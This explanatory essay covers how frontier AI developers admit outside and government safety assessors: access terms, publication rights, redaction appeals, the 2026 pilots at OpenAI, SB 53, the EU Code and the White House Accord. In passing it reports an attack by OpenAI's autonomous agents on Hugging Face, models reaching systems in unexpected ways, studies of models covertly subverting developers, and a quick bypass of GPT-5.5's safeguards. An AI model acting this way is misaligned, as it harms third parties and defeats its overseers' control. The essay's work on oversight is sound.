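An assessor who works inside a company can find records that nobody there would have thought to hand over. In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to let outside assessors work this way. According to Reuters, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. An open letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum on 18 September also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft in favour of embedding outsiders.

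NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) traces the attack to a much earlier stage of development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

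An assessor with full editorial control can still publish only what the company lets it learn and disclose. That depends largely on which systems the assessor sees, which employees it meets and what it has promised to keep secret.

### The conditions proposed in September

More than 100 people signed the forum's letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set out five minimum conditions:

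1. Assessors should be independent of the developers and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Assessors should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, through a process with a time limit.
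4. Developers should not punish assessors for unflattering findings. Assessors need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will survive a dispute.
5. Assessors should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work on risk, including private conversations with staff. Developers may make exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The signatories included people who run or work for assessors, among them Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, Miles Brundage of AVERI and Charles Foster of METR. All signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations stand to gain from generous access and secure funding, so it is fair to read the letter partly as an opening negotiating position. But the first condition would also require assessors to give up other business with the companies they assess. The signatories pointed to the AEF-1 standard as one way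 to set such terms in advance.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two definitions they rest on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence and that states its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supported its safety cases, whether its teams had followed the conditions in them, and whether its training methods rewarded deception. It also wanted them to test whether its safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them.

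OpenAI's principles let the developer request redactions and give it time to fix a problem before the public hears of it, while the letter provides for no such delay. Such a delay is ordinary practice in computer security, and it protects users when the finding is a flaw in a safeguard, so the letter may be too strict for findings of that kind. But if an assessor finds that training rewarded deception, publication gives attackers little help, and a delay mainly protects the company.

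### Talks over publication rights

OpenAI started with much more control over what assessors could publish. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it released treated an unreleased model's outputs, and anything an assessor produced by using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms were also confidential.

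The September pledges did not change this approach immediately. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of the two sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have progressed. These are anonymous accounts of a negotiation, in which both sides usually ask for more than they expect to get.

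The companies feared that people embedded in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion: company employees would watch the embedded teams, and an assessor embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and the same ones deal with several developers. But both remedies would make the assessments worse. Employees are less likely to volunteer bad news while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two companies would do little harm if it covered only individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not have embedded staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor who has seen how one company monitors its models is also better able to notice what another has neglected.

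OpenAI appears to have chosen a milder approach for its own programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A waiting period before an assessor moves on would reduce the risk of leaks without a minder in the room.

A third source told Reuters that the information an assessor needs to judge risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. No staffing rule can solve this problem. When the two overlap, the developer and the assessor argue over each redaction, and the outcome depends on who makes the final decision.

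Both companies disputed that they wanted to control everything. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, a clear change from its policy a year earlier. It said it usually removes secret details and lets assessors say when the cuts are large. Anthropic said that assessors it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to it until they know its models better.

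That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "without editorial control". Even the first half of Anthropic's answer describes what the company did better than what its contracts allowed. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports for a year, yet Anthropic still held a veto over METR's October review. Anthropic did not use it, but an assessor who knows about a veto may soften a sentence in advance without readers ever finding out.

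Reuters also saw a contract which states that developers already using it let assessors publish confidential details without the developers' consent. If the contract is accurate, some developers have accepted terms much closer to the letter's than those either company was offering.

### The terms of OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

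The table gives the main terms, with a dash where a term is unconfirmed.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six staff | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved employees | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Internal workings of models |
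| Payment | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | – |
| OpenAI approves assessor's staff | – | – | Yes | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Appeals | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | – |
| Who sees the full findings | – | – | The same committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

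Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to vet outsiders who will read its internal files, but "conflict of interest" is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to exclude a known critic.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI may only "request" redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of the managers who negotiate redactions, so the appeal has some value. But nobody from outside OpenAI and its foundation helps decide the appeal, and an assessor who loses has no further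 appeal under these terms.

METR's task shows how a company can set the boundaries of an assessment and still leave the assessor some freedom. OpenAI chose its largest training run, which is sensible because new abilities and new kinds of failure are likely to appear there first. But Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise that METR will set its own priorities within that run and repeat or change its searches as it learns more. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.

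Goodfire fits the description of an independent assessor least well. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work can make models safer, but it does not give the public an independent assessment. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would be awkward for Goodfire to criticise a company that once hoped to buy it and may hope to again.

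### Results from unreleased models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to that model's raw chain of thought, but it is not allowed to publish any results related to such models. Its public report will therefore cover only models that OpenAI has already released, while the committee will receive the complete findings.

Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 50% from an internal one. The second figure matters more because it suggests that the tests become less effective as models improve, but the public report could contain only the first. Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers might learn that something was missing, but not that the tests had missed half of the internal model's deceptive answers.

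OpenAI can fairly argue that trade secrecy and the fear of a race justify some restriction, but those reasons mostly stop applying when the model goes on sale. OpenAI's 2025 contract reflected this by defining a non-public model as one the company had not released by the proposed publication date. If the same definition applies to the pilot, Transluce could wait for the release and then ask to publish.

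Some models never go on sale, however. If a company abandons a model because it behaved badly, this rule might keep the public from ever seeing the results. The rule also covers the models that a company's own staff use to write its code and train its next system. Outsiders know least about these models, and embedding assessors in the company was supposed to help most with them.

The committee's access to the full findings partly makes up for this, because the committee can demand changes before a model is released and the public cannot. The arrangement also meets the letter's condition that assessors should be able to speak to a company's board without a filter. However, the public will have little means of judging whether the committee acts on what it reads.

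### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records. Without access to them, it would ask OpenAI to attest that the system had been off. OpenAI could confirm this, correct it or decline to answer.

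Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, so it makes sense to check a remark before publishing it. A formal statement from the company is also worth more than an engineer's remark, because a company that signs a false statement about its monitoring has deceived its assessor and perhaps its investors, not merely made a mistake as an engineer might.

But the company can refuse to confirm the very facts that nobody wrote down. Publishing the refusal helps because readers can draw their own conclusions from it. They can infer more if Apollo is allowed to describe the question in detail. For example, "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring" is a much weaker warning than a description of the gap in monitoring.

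The procedure can also expose Apollo's source. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what someone has told Apollo. If only five people knew that the monitoring was off, OpenAI can narrow the source to those five. Apollo could protect its source by searching for documents first, but only if it has wide access to them.

Apollo's access to employees is also limited. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the embedded team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but that does not help an employee who wants to report something quietly, since the company would learn of the conversation before it began.

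### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason for caution. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent audit of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

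OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations, but did not disclose what they were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter. They denied any foul play in their communication with METR. The Information had published an article on concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and the three also denied leaking those concerns. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company, and feared that OpenAI would use the affair to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

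Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang gave a different reason, saying OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it after she asked them to.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about Korbak's dismissal without the evidence, and the accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company can assign someone to talk to an assessor and still have rules about which files that person may share and how. The published statements are consistent with Korbak having broken such a rule while doing his job in good faith, and also with OpenAI having enforced a minor rule because it disliked what METR was learning.

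Employees can become more careful without knowing which version is true. If the boundary between helping an assessor and breaching confidentiality is unclear, and a mistake can get them fired, saying less is safer. In the earlier example, where one employee in ten would reveal an error, 15 interviews had a 79% chance of exposing it. If fear halves the number willing to speak, the chance falls to 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The assessor would complete 15 interviews in either case and might not notice the difference.

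A list of approved employees could help, because everyone on it would know they have permission to talk to assessors. It would help more if the company also promised in writing not to punish employees for answering assessors' questions honestly. The letter's fourth condition protects assessors from retaliation, but not the employees who speak to them.

The three researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with it six weeks after the dismissals.

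### Apollo's right to describe its own limits

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. Each of the two planned reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

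The right to state an assessment's limits matters because readers can mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one. Apollo set out to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo could study only the first, the headline "Apollo found no subversion" would be true but badly misleading. Apollo could correct that impression by stating the limits without revealing trade secrets, so OpenAI would have little excuse for redacting the correction.

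Apollo used the right within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole of Apollo's assignment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 5 December). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. He said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

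The word "initial" may explain part of the dispute. OpenAI might see access to one part of one model's training as a starting point, while Apollo took it for the whole assessment. Apollo's complaint is serious in either case, because four months is a short time to negotiate for more. The access would also be too narrow to answer most of Apollo's questions. If one of a company's ten training runs had rewarded subversion, an assessor who could study only one run, chosen at random, would have a 10% chance of picking it. The chance would be lower if the company chose the run and avoided those it was worried about. Studying part of a training run also can't show how models behaved later, when staff were using them.

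Chen's response also shows that an assessor who uses the right risks losing the company's goodwill. Apollo needs that goodwill to obtain wider access, but OpenAI treated a public statement about the limits as a hostile move in the negotiation. A less confident assessor, or one that depended on the company for income, might have saved the complaint for the final report.

### The pledge and the pilots

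The pilots do not give assessors employee-like access. Transluce says almost exactly this about its own pilot. Apollo said before the December dispute that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees point out what an assessor has overlooked.

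Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in credible assessors without being forced to, but he does not think the pilots fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and did not mention the pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating to a weaker promise, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

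OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that it should start small. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said it was giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company that has never had outsiders among its researchers will want to test its security arrangements before giving them full access. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

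A narrow scope can make an assessment more useful if the claim being assessed is equally narrow. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. An assessor with full access to one training run can give a firm answer about that run, whereas one with a little access to everything may have to qualify every conclusion. Narrow access becomes a problem when the company asks for a verdict on a broad claim. Nightingale's researchers made this complaint about Apollo's pilot in a memo, writing that the access is less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims" that Apollo is supposed to examine.

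Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This will give some evidence of whether the scope grows. If OpenAI refuses most of the requests, it will be hard to keep describing the pilots as a first step.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on access, at least with METR, whose "employee-like" arrangement comes closer to the pledge than anything in OpenAI's pilots. Anthropic has been less generous about publication. It made redactions to METR's November study, so METR learned a great deal that it could not share. Transluce will learn less, and it too will have to leave out everything about unreleased models.

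Stan notes that in September Anthropic also named Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty for the work, and said when announcing the arrangement that such assessments should not work this way. If Faculty counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic must approve, Anthropic both pays the assessor and can block its report.

Anthropic says it signs off on such reports because new assessors do not yet understand its models. That is a good reason to let the company correct mistakes before publication, but a right to comment on a draft would be enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's exercise without a right to approve the public report.

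## Governments as confidential assessors

Private assessors have to negotiate with a developer over everything they see and publish, whereas a government could set those terms by law. A government may also have information about terrorists and hostile states that no private tester has, and it answers to the public because no developer is its client.

Secret information is most useful for deciding what to test. AISI builds its tests around step-by-step accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and writing a detailed account often requires highly sensitive information about particular threats. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a group can manage the first three steps of a four-step plot but keeps failing at the last. A model helps with each of the first three steps 10% of the time and with the last one 90% of the time. A tester without the intelligence might report an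 average of 30%. A tester who had it would see that the model can usually help with the step the group can't complete, but could not explain this concern publicly without revealing what the agency knows.

Governments have made less use of their other advantages. AISI and its American counterpart test models by agreement, so a developer can decline. A government also wants its country's AI companies to succeed, which competes with its duty to the public.

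### From agreement to published result

The US government set up its testing centre as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated the first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

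AISI has given the fullest public account of what happens after such an agreement. It picks models it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, and tests some of them before release. It has also suggested retesting a model after a major update, or when outsiders find a new way to get more capability from it.

Because time before a release is short, AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, specialists spend another week or two testing the model by hand. A large jump leads to several more weeks of work, which can include studies of how much the model helps people. The first tier is the weak point because if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the slower tests that might have found it. AISI did not yet know how often this would happen.

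Testers then tell the developer privately what they found so that it can fix the problems. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI rated the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. AISI's experts found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious bypass they had verified. AISI itself could not verify the final version.

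The private feedback apparently led to a repair, and AISI's published account showed readers that no government had checked the repair. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for a second test. Transformer argues that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release, though it does not claim that this model was dangerous.

The American centre used to publish as well. But in June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre can still test models and advise developers during such a pause, but the public doesn't learn the results.

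### A full report for the authority and a shorter one for the public

Two-channel disclosure is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The developer or assessor gives a full report to a public authority and a shorter one to everyone else. If the full report describes a gap in a company's monitoring, the authority can demand that the company fix it. The public learns only that the monitoring had a significant weakness, so attackers and competitors learn little.

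Giving the full report to a government authority and a summary to the public works only if the authority has the staff to read the full report and is willing to act on it. Readers of the summary also need some reason to believe that it is faithful to the full report, which the authority can provide by comparing the two and punishing companies that mislead. If it catches a misleading summary with probability p and imposes a fine F, a company that cares only about money will be deterred when pF is larger than what it gains by misleading.

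California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both use a public and a confidential channel, but divide the material between them differently. SB 53 is a law whose main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

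| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Final since July 2025, with fines under the AI Act scheduled from August 2026 |
| What the authority receives | Incident reports, and summaries of catastrophic risk from models used internally | The full safety framework and a full report on each model |
| Which authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
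| What the public receives | The safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What developers may keep from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who checks | The state attorney general can sue | The AI Office, with outside evaluators required in many cases |
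| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires more public disclosure than the EU but routinely gives its officials less information. A Californian developer that redacts its safety framework must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It keeps the unredacted text for five years but doesn't routinely send it to the state, so an official who wanted to check a redaction would have to ask for it. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted text from the start, except for anything that national security law forbids a company to share.

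SB 53 is most useful for unreleased models. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Transluce may not publish anything on that subject from its OpenAI pilot. However, the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records act. The public will get only an annual report, starting in 2027, that combines and anonymises the incidents.

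The fines also differ greatly in their power to deter. If an authority catches one misleading document in ten, a company that submits one has an expected loss of at most $100,000 under California's maximum fine of $1 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million, so the expected loss could reach €30 million. Actual fines may be much smaller, and a company might fear the embarrassment of being caught more than either fine.

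An authority can't check incidents that nobody has to report to it. SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues say are defined narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify. The only external investigation was private. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have had to accept those limits.

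The proposed FRONTIER Act had not become federal law by early December 2026, so developers did not have to report under it. Congress would have to settle the same questions for a national system: whether the government receives the unredacted documents, what the public gets, and whether anyone outside the company must check the documents. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. An Illinois bill that AVERI endorsed in April would add to the Californian model by requiring someone to verify that companies follow their own safety policies.

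Many advocacy groups want Congress to require more than disclosure. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups ask for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and enforces. They also ask Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, a restriction that would protect SB 53.

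### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave US agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process, with no public counterpart, for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the agencies would also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers that volunteer then give the government access to covered models.

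The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", who receive early access to help protect critical infrastructure. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the American testers worked at AISI's pace, 30 days would usually be enough for the first two tiers of tests, but not for the several weeks of work that a large jump in ability requires.

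Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. But the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of models before release, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out.

The administration declined to publish the resulting framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release it. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but asks to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

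The signatories fear that a framework known only to the largest developers will favour those developers over smaller companies and open-source projects, and could lead to regulatory capture. They also argue that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law on the same subject.

The government has good reason to hide the test questions, which could show foreign agencies what American ones worry about. It is less clear whether the government should publish the exact threshold for review. Doing so would help a small developer work out whether its model is covered, but a company that wanted to avoid review could aim just below it. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the basic procedure, such as who sees a model, how long they keep it, and whether a developer can appeal. The administration could publish that procedure and still keep the tests classified, much as the publisher of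 the SAT explains its exam without releasing questions still in use.

The government could also safely publish the rules for choosing trusted partners. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that the "trusted partner" title has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible. It recommends that NIST publish criteria and that government-funded research centres, such as those run by the nonprofit MITRE, act as outside assessors of the testing standards. Their staff could examine classified tests without working for either a developer or the agency that wrote the tests.

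The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had asked officials how much the industry had influenced it.

### Anthropic and the British institute

While the American centre was not publishing, AISI was more likely to tell the public what a new model could do. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

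Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Anthropic said the same day that it would give "wide-ranging access" to the private institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That institute may get a much closer look than AISI would have had, but its review does not replace AISI's classified knowledge of threats.

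Later that month, it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House said this was "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

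If a model can find serious flaws in government computer systems, American officials will understandably want to know before even a friendly foreign government does. But if the reviews happen one after the other, the second may not happen at all. If the Americans use their full 30 days and AISI then needs three weeks, the developer has to hold the model for more than seven weeks or release it before AISI has finished. The two governments could avoid the delay by testing at the same time and agreeing on what each may share.

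Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His assurance suggests that the hold was temporary. But AISI still depends on the companies' cooperation, and the episode showed that the US government can ask them to withhold it.

### Who directs the American centre

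The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, an arrangement that is supposed to keep it at some distance from the president's staff. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had informally taken over some of the department's supervision, citing two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story.

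An earlier report supports theirs. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information's source for the move was a White House official. A senior Commerce official added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage it.

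Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. It dismissed one director in April within days of hiring him, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

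The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up an administration task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

Neither report offers evidence that anyone changed a finding. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no findings to compare with what it privately told the White House or the companies. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data. AI tests can't always be that open, because some results would help attackers. But the centre could still publish scores for models already on sale, as it did for DeepSeek V4, without helping attackers much. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

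### The Accord's auditors

The White House asked the companies to hire their own outside assessors. On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the American centre test its models, is not among the six signatories.

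The Accord itself set no dates. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced the following ones, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A staff team that watches over the safety of its models, an outside auditor under contract, and a public timetable for technical safety controls |
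| January 2027 | Basic in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, a review by independent board members of whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes the summer's incidents well, so the companies at least have to plan for a danger that has already caused harm.

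The auditor's deadline is much easier to meet. A company can satisfy it by signing a contract on 31 December, and no date has been set for finishing the audit. An audit that began that day and took six weeks, as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI did, would end on 11 February. The board members are supposed to meet before then, so they may have to judge compliance in January without the auditor's findings. Companies that already work with outside assessors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could have findings sooner.

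The announced deadlines also leave open who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest, since her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the government required accreditation. But her question is fair, because a company might meet the deadline either with a demanding assessor that has wide access or with a firm that depends on it for income and checks only paperwork.

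None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government. An auditor's findings could therefore remain with the company and its board, and the public might learn only that the company had hired an auditor. Some results will probably appear anyway, because Apollo and Transluce have negotiated the right to publish reports on their work at OpenAI. Whether the other companies' auditors publish anything will depend on similar private contracts. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

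## How structured deliberation among experts works and what it achieves

Whether an assessor works for a nonprofit, a company or a government, somebody has to decide what the test results mean. Two results from 2025 about AI and biological weapons suggest opposite conclusions. In April, OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with access to language models and the rest with only the internet. The three most important tasks were finished by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*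 by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

With groups of that size, the difference was about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Neither test measured whether someone who wanted to start an epidemic could obtain the materials or avoid arrest. More tests would help, but experts would still have to estimate how likely an epidemic is. The simplest way to get an estimate is to have several experts meet and discuss the question, but psychologists have documented problems with such discussions for decades.

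### What goes wrong in an ordinary meeting

People often defer to the majority or to whoever is most senior. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it about a third of the time. They conformed much less when they wrote their answers in private.

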